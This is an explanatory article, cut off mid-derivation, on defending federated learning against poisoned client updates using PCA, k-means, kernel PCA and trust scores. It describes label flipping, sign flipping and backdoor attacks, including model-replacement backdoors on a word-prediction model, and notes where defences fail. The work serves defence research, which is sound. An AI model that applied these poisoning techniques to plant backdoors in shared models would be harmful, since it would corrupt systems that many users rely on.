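# Detecting poisoned federated learning updates with PCA and autoencoder reconstruction error

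## What is a poisoned federated update?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates into a new shared model. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google uses this method to train language models for its phone keyboard, Gboard.

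A poisoned update is an update from a client that makes the model worse in general or wrong about particular inputs. The server cannot check the training data because it never sees them, but it can compare the updates, which are long vectors of numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which these vectors vary most. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and its reconstruction error should be high for updates unlike the ones it was trained on. Whether either method catches an attacker depends on what the attacker changed and how much honest updates differ from each other.

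### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each of these clients runs ordinary gradient descent on its own examples, for one or more passes, and returns the parameters it ends up with. The server then averages what comes back, weighting each client by its number of training examples:

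$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the client's number of examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples over the clients in the round. The weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the server gets the same new model if clients send only the change from the old model.

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently (1.0, 2.0), and three clients. Clients A and B have 100 examples each and client C has 200, so their weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. After local training, A sends the change (+0.2, −0.1), B sends (+0.4, +0.1) and C sends (+0.3, −0.2). The weighted average is (+0.3, −0.1), and the new model is (1.3, 1.9). If C is malicious and reverses the signs of its change before sending it, the average becomes (0.0, +0.1). The first parameter then stays at 1.0 and the second rises to 2.1 instead of falling to 1.9, even though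 two of the three clients are honest.

Even the updates from honest clients A and B differed in the second parameter. Some of that difference is chance, but much of it comes from the data. Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples are a random sample from the same pool, so that each client's training loss equals the whole population's loss on average. Real client data are usually non-IID. McMahan and colleagues built both cases from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 clients holding 600 images each. For the IID version, they shuffled the images before distributing them. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two of the ten digits. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classes the non-IID split as label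 distribution skew, one of several ways client data can differ, and notes that most experiments on artificial splits have focused on it.

The main difficulty in detecting poisoned updates is that honest clients can also send unusual ones. For example, a client whose data contains only the digits three and eight sends an update that looks different from the others. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that outlier-based detectors may have trouble telling such natural variation from an attack.

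### What a malicious client can change

Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the learning process or its result. They also distinguish targeted attacks, which damage one task and leave the others alone, from untargeted attacks, which lower overall performance.

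Label flipping is a form of targeted data poisoning. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, say airplane and bird, relabels every airplane on the client's device as a bird, and then lets the normal software train. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or tamper with the software. The client computes its update correctly, but from partly mislabeled data. If the client has ten classes, most of its labels are still correct.

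Sign flipping and additive noise are untargeted model poisoning attacks. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses both to test an autoencoder-based detector. A sign-flipping client trains properly and then reverses the sign of every number in its update, as client C did above. The length of the vector stays the same, so a rule that rejects unusually large updates will let it through. An additive-noise client adds Gaussian noise to its update.

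A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird and otherwise works normally. The attacker in the paper controls the client's data, training procedure, learning rate and final weights, and may change them from round to round, but does not control the server's averaging or the other clients. The attacker can therefore enlarge its update so that averaging does not dilute it, a technique the paper calls model replacement. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, eight malicious clients were enough for the backdoor to work half the time, while an attacker who poisoned only training data needed 400 for the same result.

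Papers use the word "backdoor" inconsistently. In one test by Li and colleagues, the "backdoor" makes the model read the digit 7 as a 5 without any special trigger. This has the same aim as label flipping but uses model replacement to achieve it. Their sentiment-analysis test uses a backdoor in the stricter sense, because the model classifies any tweet containing the phrase "I ate a sandwich" as positive.

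### How much damage label flipping does

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) proposed a PCA defence and made the measurements that serve as the historical baseline. They used two sets of small images with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Fifty clients shared the training data in an IID split, the server picked five of them per round, and training ran for 200 rounds. They measured harm by source-class recall, the percentage of test images of the attacked class that the final model still labels correctly. The table gives the loss of recall in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for three of their six class pairs.

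| Share of malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dog → cat | 0 | 3.21 | 7.92 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trouser → dress | 0.12 | 0.42 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt → T-shirt | −1 | 2.19 | 7.34 | 9.81 | 19.9 | 39 | 43.4 |

A single malicious client (2%) has no visible effect here, and five do moderate harm. At 40%, the CIFAR-10 model no longer recognises any dogs, but its overall accuracy falls only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so an operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss the failure. With 10% malicious clients, the recall of the eight classes outside the attack changed by at most 0.34 points in total. It is also hard to guess which classes are fragile. The clean model misclassified 200 dogs as cats and only 16 airplanes as birds, yet Tolpegin and colleagues found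 the airplane attack more damaging at most attack strengths.

The damage from poisoning fades after malicious clients stop taking part, so even late detection helps a defender. When the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall dropped while they were active, recovered soon after they left and ended at about the level of an unpoisoned run, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. Attackers who joined after round 75 did lasting harm only because training ended before the model could recover. If at least one malicious client was in the final round, recall ended 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if none was. With five malicious clients among 50, a random draw of five contains none of them about 58% of the time, which helps to explain why recall varied so much from one round to the next.

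These figures do not carry over directly to other settings. In an IID split, 30% of the clients hold about 30% of the dogs. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) separated the share of malicious clients from the share of source-class data they held, using ten non-IID clients that were training only the last layer of an already accurate sketch classifier. Malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. When half the clients were malicious but held only 21.4% of the circles, the model mistook 0.6% of test circles for donuts, the same as with no attack. A different set of three malicious clients, holding 64.3% of the circles, raised the figure to 12.6%. The effect of label flipping depends on the share of source-class data that the attacker relabels, and the share of clients is only a rough proxy for it. By contrast, a backdoor trigger in the same system succeeded more often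 with more malicious clients, on 21.9% of test images with three and 31.3% with five, while lowering ordinary accuracy by about half a point.

The percentages on the right of the table are also hard to imagine in a large consumer system. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They put the realistic share of compromised clients for data poisoning nearer 0.1%, and at that level their untargeted attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% under plain averaging. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one bad client is already 10%, although Shejwalkar and colleagues think contracts and professionally maintained software make an attack unlikely there.

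### Removing clients or limiting them

A server can respond to poisoning by detecting clients that look malicious and leaving their updates out of the average. Alternatively, it can use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits how far any client can pull the result, without labelling any client malicious. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced Krum, which selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ the assumed number of malicious ones. Another rule uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances (optionally weighted) to all the updates. According to *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019), it withstands arbitrary corruption of up to half the total weight.

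Li and colleagues argue for detection. For a simple linear model, they show that the expected damage in a round is proportional to malicious clients' share of the averaging weight. Excluding those clients therefore brings the damage to zero, provided the detector identifies them correctly, whereas a robust rule only reduces it. Robust rules can also lower accuracy when client data differ. In a non-IID CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and the geometric median 84.6%, but Krum reached only 46.9% because it discards every update but one. A defence can also work without excluding any client. Perifanis and Pavlidis tried FLTrust, which weights each update by its agreement with one that the server computes on its own clean data. Every client kept some weight in every round, and the error on circles still fell from 12.6% to 0.8%. The two approaches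 can also be combined by running a detector before a robust rule.

Four measures describe a detector's performance. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags. This differs from the source-class recall above, which describes the shared model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that the detector flags.

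Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious, and a detector flags 12 clients, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 8/12, or 67%, recall is 80%, F1 is 73% and the false positive rate is 4/90, or 4.4%. Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never flags anyone scores 90%. Precision depends heavily on how common attackers are, so experiments with 30% malicious clients do not test how precise a detector is when attackers are rare. With one malicious client in 1,000 and the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would flag about 44 honest clients and usually the one attacker, for a precision below 2%.

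### Why the server has to see each update

All of this assumes that the server can see each client's update. In the three-client example, the poisoned average was (0.0, +0.1). Many combinations of three updates give that average, most of them with no poisoned update, so the server can't identify client C as the attacker from the average alone.

Many federated systems deliberately hide individual updates because they leak information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, note that in a typical next-word model some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone inspecting the update on the server could find out which words the user typed. Their remedy, secure aggregation, reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number,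 which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3. A and B share the number 7, A and C share −3, and B and C share 4. A sends 0.2 + 7 − 3 = 4.2, B sends 0.4 − 7 + 4 = −2.6 and C sends −0.3 + 3 − 4 = −1.3. Each message hides the client's update, but the shared numbers cancel when the messages are added, leaving the correct sum, 0.3. The full protocol applies this to whole vectors, uses modular arithmetic and handles phones that drop out.

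Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, report that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation protocols at scale. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022) observes that secure aggregation conflicts with detection because the server cannot run any defence directly on each update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it also makes their backdoor attack easier, since nobody can trace an anomalous update to its sender.

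*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a protocol in which each client proves that its hidden update stays within set size limits, while the server learns only the sum of the updates. This stops a client from sending an enormous vector, but not from flipping the update's sign, which leaves its size unchanged, and label flipping need not break a size limit either. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) reviews other designs that compute similarity scores on encrypted updates or test clients in groups. The PCA defence of Tolpegin and colleagues and the autoencoder of Li and colleagues both take individual update vectors as input, so an operator who uses them as designed has to let the server read every client's update.

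## How does PCA make label-flipping clients visible?

A server can't compare updates by inspection, even if it can read all of them, because the vectors are too long. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) trained a small digit classifier with about 22,000 parameters and ResNet18, a larger image classifier with about 11 million. PCA replaces each vector with a few coordinates that keep as much of the variation between updates as possible. With two coordinates, each update becomes a point on a plot, and updates from clients that train towards a different goal may form a separate cluster.

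### The directions of greatest variance

The server first centres the updates by subtracting their average from each one. It usually standardises them too, dividing each parameter by its standard deviation across the updates, so that a few highly variable parameters don't drown out the rest. Call the resulting vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The first principal component is the direction $v$, a vector of length one, that maximises

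$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot x_i)^2$$

This quantity is the variance of the updates along $v$. The second component maximises this variance among all directions at right angles to the first. Both components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so standard software computes them directly. The coordinates of update $i$ on the plot are its dot products with the two components.

Suppose four clients send updates with two parameters each: A sends (7, 4), B (6, 5), C (4, 1) and D (3, 2). The average is (5, 3), and centring gives (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Both parameters have the same variance, so standardising would change only the scale. The direction of greatest variance is the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Along it, A and B are both at 2.1, and C and D are both at −2.1. This coordinate alone accounts for 90% of the variance and shows that the clients fall into two pairs.

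PCA does not use any information about which clients are malicious, so an attack shows up on the plot only if the gap between malicious and honest updates is one of the largest sources of variance. If a share $m$ of the updates is malicious and the averages of the two groups are a distance $d$ apart, the gap adds $m(1-m)d^2$ to the variance along its direction. With 20% malicious updates it adds $0.16d^2$, but with 2% it adds only about $0.02d^2$, so a lone attacker among 50 clients needs a gap nearly three times as large to contribute as much. The attack is more likely to show up if the server runs PCA only on the parameters where the attack makes a large difference and honest clients mostly agree.

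### Why a flipped label shows in the last layer

For label flipping, those parameters are in the last layer of the network. This layer receives a vector of features $h$ and computes a score $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$ for each class $c$, where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and bias of that class's output node. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class:

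$$L = -\log p_{\text{label}} = -z_{\text{label}} + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c$. The first term contributes −1 if $c$ is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. Writing $y_c$ for a number that is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, and applying the chain rule to $z_c$, gives the gradient for the node's weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,h$$

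Suppose the model gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for cat. An honest client labels it as a dog, so its gradient at the dog node is (0.7 − 1)$h$, or −0.3$h$. A malicious client labels it as a cat and gets +0.7$h$, a difference of exactly $h$. At the cat node, the honest client gets +0.2$h$ and the malicious one −0.8$h$, a difference of $h$ in the opposite direction. Both clients get the same gradient at every other output node. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, the honest client moves the dog weights towards the features of this dog and the malicious client moves them away.

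The honest and flipped gradients differ by $h$ however good the model is. As the model learns, the probability of "dog" approaches 1, so the honest gradient shrinks towards zero and the flipped one grows towards $h$. Flipped labels should therefore stand out more clearly once the model is reasonably accurate.

A real update sums the gradients of many examples. If a tenth of a client's pictures are dogs, flipping their labels shifts the average gradient at the dog node by a tenth of the average dog's feature vector, while the other nine-tenths of the data contribute as before. This is exact only for the first step of local training, because the honest and poisoned models give different probabilities after that.

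Label flipping also changes the earlier layers, but the effect is hard to find there. Jebreel and colleagues point out that early layers mostly extract features common to all classes, that many parameters are redundant, and that errors from all the output nodes mix as they propagate back through the network. To measure the effect, they had one client train ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 twice, once with correct labels and once with cat images relabelled as dogs, and compared the two updates.

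| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Source and target nodes | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other output nodes | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

This is a single comparison, but it agrees well with the derivation. At the source and target nodes, the flipped gradient is almost three times as long as the honest one and points in largely the opposite direction. The difference nearly disappears in the whole update, which has 11 million parameters.

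### From updates to a plot

The defence of Tolpegin and colleagues applies PCA to the source-class node alone. It has five steps:

1. Choose a class that an attacker may have relabelled, and a set of training rounds to examine.
2. For each client in each of those rounds, subtract the global model from the model that the client returned.
3. Keep only the parameters connected to the output node of the suspected class.
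4. Pool the resulting vectors from all the rounds and standardise them.
5. Compute two principal components and plot every vector as a point.

Tolpegin and colleagues applied this method to rounds 10 to 200 of their CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST experiments, with 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% malicious clients. Five of the 50 clients took part in each round, so each plot shows about 950 updates. At 2%, the one malicious client takes part in about one round in ten and contributes only about 19 of those updates. In all eight plots, the malicious updates formed a separate cluster. The method can therefore expose an attack too weak to do measurable harm, since a single malicious client hardly lowered recall in the same set-up.

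A server usually doesn't know which class is under attack, so it has to repeat the procedure for every class, which means ten plots for CIFAR-10. Each plot covers all possible target classes, because it uses only the source node. By the derivation above, a dog-to-cat attack should split the plot for "cat" as well as the one for "dog". The server would not be able to tell from the plots alone which of the two classes the attacker relabelled, but it doesn't need to know that to exclude the client.

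The evidence for the method is visual. Tolpegin and colleagues plotted malicious updates as blue crosses and honest ones as yellow circles, but a real server would have to find the boundary between them using unlabelled points. They give no rule for drawing that boundary and don't count the clients it would misclassify, so they report no precision, recall or false positive rate for the detector. All eight plots come from IID data and, as Jebreel and colleagues note, the models were simple.

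Another practical problem is that a plot pooling 190 rounds is available only when training is nearly over. Tolpegin and colleagues propose that the server ban flagged clients from future rounds, and also suggest clustering each round's updates before averaging them. In their set-up, a single round would give the server only five points to cluster.

### Why the plots show no drift

Honest updates change as the model learns, so a plot that pools many rounds could show updates from round 10 and round 200 in different places even without an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues call this gradient drift and report that it does not affect their method.

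The algorithm as printed explains part of this. Step 2 subtracts the global model after the current round, which is the average of the models that the clients returned in that round. Each vector is therefore the difference between a client's model and its round's average, and the five vectors of a round add up to zero. This subtraction removes any movement that all five clients share before PCA is applied. Subtracting the model from which the clients began the round would keep that shared movement in the data, which could spread the rounds out across the plot.

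Centring each round removes changes in the average update, but not changes in the spread of honest updates or in the gap between honest and malicious updates, so it can't fully explain why malicious points from early and late rounds stayed together. If the feature vector $h$ for the source class had rotated substantially during training, those points would have landed in different places. The gap was therefore apparently quite stable from round 10 onwards.

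The subtraction also makes a client's position depend on which other clients are in the round. Let $g$ be the gap between a malicious and an honest update. With one malicious client among five, that client lies at $0.8g$ from the round's average and the honest ones at $-0.2g$. With three, the malicious clients lie at $0.4g$ and the honest ones at $-0.6g$. If all five are malicious, they all lie at zero, as honest clients do in a clean round. This matters little in the published plots, because even at 20% malicious clients, a random draw of five contains three or more of them only about 5% of the time. It should make the two groups harder to separate at 40% or 50%, where label flipping does the most damage, but Tolpegin and colleagues show no plots for those shares.

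### From a picture to a rule

An automatic defence has to split the points into groups and then decide which group to discard. Most later work splits them with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until the groups stop changing. With two centres, k-means nearly always returns two groups, even if every client is honest, so a server that always discards one group will lose good updates when there is no attack. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises defences with a fixed number of clusters for discarding good updates, and attributes the loss to differences between the clients' data.

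Li, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Mitigation of Label-Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Systems*, re-tested the defence of Tolpegin and colleagues and reported better results when they combined k-means with kernel PCA. Kernel PCA starts from a table of similarities between every pair of updates, often computed as $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for neighbouring updates and close to 0 for distant ones. The principal components of this table can separate groups that no linear projection would, such as a ring of points around a central cluster. Based on the last-layer derivation, the advantage over ordinary PCA should be small on IID data, because flipping shifts an update in a nearly fixed direction that ordinary PCA can already find. Kernel PCA can help more when the honest updates themselves form several groups.

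The simplest way to choose between two clusters is to call the smaller one malicious. Jebreel and colleagues describe this as the usual practice in earlier clustering defences. It requires an honest majority in each round, not just overall. If the server draws five clients from 50, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 0.5% of rounds when 10% of all clients are malicious, in 5% of rounds when 20% are, and in 15% when 30% are. In those rounds the rule keeps the malicious clients and discards the honest ones. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) object that a server does not know how many clients are malicious. Their backdoor defence, *RFLBAT*, also combines PCA with k-means.

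### Clustering the gradients directly

Jebreel and colleagues use PCA only to visualize the data and cluster the gradients directly. Their defence also does not need a separate run for each class. In each round, the server adds up the lengths of all the clients' gradients at each output node and takes the two nodes with the largest totals as the likely source and target. This follows from the derivation, because honest and malicious clients agree about the other classes, so those gradients shrink as the model learns, while the conflict over the two attacked classes keeps the gradients at their nodes large.

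The server then splits the gradients at these two nodes into two clusters with k-means. To score each cluster, it finds each member's largest angle to any other member, averages these angles, and multiplies the average by the cluster's share of all clients. It treats the cluster with the lower score as malicious. Suppose 6 of 20 clients form a cluster with an average angle of 40°, and the other 14 form one with 90°. The scores are 0.3 × 40 = 12 and 0.7 × 90 = 63, so the server discards the six. With ten clients in each cluster and the same angles, the scores are 20 and 45, so the server still discards the tighter cluster. If the clusters are equally tight, it discards the smaller one.

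Jebreel and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of three sets of gradients to see which parts of an update to analyze. For the mildly non-IID data, they used a standard method, drawing each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. Smaller values of α make clients more different. In every case, 30% of the updates were malicious.

| Data | Whole update | Output layer | Source and target nodes |
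|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID, 100 clients | separates | separates | separates |
| CIFAR-10, IID, 20 clients | does not separate | separates | separates |
| MNIST, mild non-IID, 100 clients | harder to separate | harder to separate | best separation |
| CIFAR-10, mild non-IID, 20 clients | very hard to separate | very hard to separate | clearer separation |

The attack is harder to see when the model is larger or the clients are less similar, and the two effects add up. These plots support Tolpegin and colleagues' decision to discard most of the update, though the plots were again judged by eye.

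Label-flipping clients are harder to distinguish when every client holds only one class. Jebreel and colleagues gave each of 100 clients a single MNIST digit, so that ten clients held sevens and ten held ones, and had four of the ten clients with sevens relabel them as ones. The updates formed a separate cluster for each digit, and the four malicious clients were right next to the honest clients with ones. A client that has only sevens and labels them all as ones trains towards nearly the same goal as a client that really has ones.

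For such data, the defence replaces k-means with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters. The server looks for two clusters whose average gradient is largest at the same output node and discards the smaller cluster. It also discards every update that belongs to no cluster. On MNIST, this removed the attackers without excluding any honest clients. However, discarding unclustered updates would also remove an honest client that is the only one with its class. The experiment did not test this case, since each digit had about ten clients.

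The server has to know which kind of data the clients hold before it can choose between the two procedures. Jebreel and colleagues suggest looking at the shape of the PCA plot, asking the clients which classes they hold, or checking the signs of the bias gradients, which are negative for classes a client has and positive for those it lacks. A malicious client can lie about its classes, and its bias gradients are also misleading because they reflect the flipped labels.

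With up to 50% malicious clients, the defence kept source-class accuracy high on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews. The IID MNIST result is weak evidence, since plain averaging also did well there. CIFAR-10 with mild non-IID data is a harder test. To measure how much source-class accuracy fluctuated during training, Jebreel and colleagues divided its standard deviation by its mean. With 40% malicious clients, this ratio was 0.28 under plain averaging and 0.15 under their defence, close to the 0.14 of a run without an attack. On IID CIFAR-10, the defence's ratio rose from 0.14 at 40% malicious clients to 0.24 at 50%. The good final accuracy they report at 50% is an average over the last ten rounds, so the defence may have made more mistakes earlier in training.

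### Asking a second dataset

*SecureFed* avoids choosing a cluster by size or shape alone. Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *SecureFed*, reduce each update to five principal components, use k-means to find anomalies and give each client an anomaly score. The server then applies each client's update to a temporary copy of the model and measures the loss on a dataset of its own. A trust score combines the two results with the length of the update:

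$$T_c = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{A_c}{\tau}\right) + \beta\left(1 - \frac{L_c}{\max L}\right) + \gamma\,\frac{G_c}{\max G}$$

Here $A_c$ is the anomaly score of client $c$, $\tau$ is a threshold, $L_c$ is the loss, $G_c$ is the length of the update, and α, β and γ are weights. The server sorts clients into high, uncertain and low trust and gives each group a different weight in the average, so a suspicious client loses influence gradually.

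The test used 20 clients with IID MNIST data and three rounds of training, and 30% to 48% of the clients flipped labels. The server used another collection of handwritten digits instead of truly synthetic data. When 48% of the clients flipped labels, the defence raised the model's accuracy from 84.42% to 92.50%. At 30%, accuracy was already 92.71% without the defence, which raised it only to 93.11%.

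Kavuri and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The full system detected 75% of malicious clients. Without PCA, the rate fell by about a ninth, to 66.75%, and without the second dataset it fell by about half, to 38.25%. They do not report how many honest clients ended up in the low-trust group. The last term of the trust score is also risky because it rewards long updates, so an attacker who enlarges an update to survive averaging would earn trust. Kavuri and colleagues warn that treating divergent clients as malicious becomes less reliable when client data differ, a condition they did not test.

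### Choosing a cluster by similarity

Two other defences compare updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. *BART-FL* (Jueal Mia and Hadi Amini, 2025) presents one designed against backdoors in federations of organisations. According to *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server reduces the updates with PCA, computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients and uses k-means to form two clusters from these similarities. It then chooses the benign cluster by a vote over three statistics: the average similarity of individual clients, the average similarity of each cluster, and the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The server averages only the updates in that cluster. Voting makes the choice less vulnerable to one misleading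 statistic, but all three are calculated from the same similarities and can be wrong together.

In *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026), the server takes the last layer of each update, reduces it to two coordinates with PCA and forms two clusters with k-means. It then uses a single criterion to identify the malicious cluster, choosing the one with the higher average cosine similarity between its updates. Tabassum and Wu reason that attackers send similar updates because they share one goal, while honest clients' updates spread out because they train on varied data. The server also drops updates that lie far from the centre of their cluster.

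A second check compares each client with its own past, because the attackers in these experiments poison their data only every third round. The server keeps a running average of each client's updates and flags clients whose latest update points in an unusual direction. For each parameter, it then reverses the step if too few of the remaining clients agree on the step's sign.

The attack is a backdoor that also flips labels. Malicious clients add a small plus symbol to all images of one class, such as sandals, and label them as another, such as sneakers. With 20 clients, 30% of them malicious, the trigger worked on 100% of Fashion-MNIST test images and 77.5% of CIFAR-10 images under plain averaging. *STAR-FL* lowered these rates to 3.6% and 4.1%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 92.33% to 89.96% on Fashion-MNIST and from 78.11% to 72.58% on CIFAR-10. An earlier defence that relies on signs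 alone left the trigger working on 48.6% and 43.6% of images, so removing clients helped at this share of attackers.

PCA's contribution to this is less clear. In tests with 10% malicious clients, the PCA clustering alone held the trigger's success rate to 2.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.6% on CIFAR-10. The sign rule alone, which removes no clients, held it to 1.3% and 4.7%. Two of the 20 clients were malicious in these tests, and the server picks ten clients per round. Both attackers are present in only about 24% of rounds, so in the other rounds the server has no pair of malicious updates to compare. The step that drops updates far from a cluster's centre may have caught a lone attacker, but the results do not show its effect separately.

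### Are malicious updates more alike than honest ones?

Jebreel and colleagues' experiments test the idea behind *STAR-FL* in a different way, by including FoolsGold, an older defence that reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other. FoolsGold worked on IID CIFAR-10, where photographs vary so much that honest clients' updates differed more than attackers' did. It failed on IID MNIST, where the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Handwritten digits vary little, so the honest updates were very similar, and FoolsGold penalised them and let attackers through. It also did badly when each client had a single digit, because honest clients with the same digit sent similar updates.

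The similarity of clients' updates therefore depends on the data as much as on the attack. Jebreel and colleagues found that attackers usually formed the denser cluster on IID and mildly non-IID data, but their rule combines density with cluster size, which helps it avoid flagging honest clients whose updates happen to be alike.

The rule in *STAR-FL* may succeed simply because malicious clients are the minority, rather than for its stated reason. PCA centres the points, so the average of all the clients lies at the origin. With 30% malicious clients and a gap $g$ between the groups, the malicious group is centred $0.7g$ from the origin and the honest group $0.3g$ away on the opposite side. The malicious points therefore all lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, while the honest points lie all around it. If both groups have a standard deviation of $0.3g$ in each direction, the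 average cosine similarity is about 0.79 within the malicious group and 0.31 within the honest group, even though the groups are equally tight. If malicious clients were the majority in a round, the rule would tend to pick the honest ones.

With non-IID data, Tabassum and Wu estimate the number of clusters instead of fixing it at two, and they skip the step that drops distant updates, to avoid excluding unusual honest clients. The table gives the percentage of triggered images on which the attack still succeeded.

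| Data | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, α = 1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 13.0 |

Tabassum and Wu say the results are weaker because malicious updates "also become highly diverse" when client data differ. Attackers with different mixes of classes no longer send similar updates, even if they plant the same trigger, so the criterion cannot rely on that similarity. On CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients, ordinary accuracy was also only 42.68% at α = 0.5, compared with 72.58% on IID data. Without an undefended run on the same split, we cannot tell how much of that loss came from the uneven data and how much from the server excluding honest clients.

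## How can principal components give each update a score?

A server that clusters updates still has to decide which cluster is malicious. It can avoid that decision by scoring every update and removing those with the highest scores. With PCA, the score can be either how far an update extends along the principal components or how much of it lies outside their span.

### Splitting an update in two

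Let $x$ be a centred update, and let the columns of the matrix $U$ be the first few principal components. Then $U^\top x$ lists the update's coordinates in the subspace, and $UU^\top x$ is the point of the subspace closest to $x$. The remainder, $x - UU^\top x$, is at right angles to the subspace, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \lVert U^\top x\rVert^2 + \lVert x - UU^\top x\rVert^2$$

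The first term is the squared length of the projection, and the second is the squared residual.

Suppose the subspace has a single component, (0.6, 0.8). The centred update (5, 10) has a squared length of 125. Its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so its squared residual is 125 − 11² = 4 and its residual is 2. The update (−3, 6) has a squared length of 45, a projection of 3 and a residual of 6. A server that flags long projections would remove (5, 10), while one that flags large residuals would remove (−3, 6). Published defences use both rules. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the attack lies inside or outside the subspace.

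### When the attack becomes the top component

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the updates is malicious and that the malicious average differs from the honest average by a vector $\delta$. The overall average then lies $\varepsilon\delta$ away from the honest one. After centring, the honest updates are centred on $-\varepsilon\delta$ and the malicious ones on $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$. The first group adds $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2\,\delta\delta^\top$ to the covariance matrix and the second adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\delta\delta^\top$, which sum to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta\delta^\top$. With $\Sigma_H$ and $\Sigma_M$ for the covariance within each group, the total is

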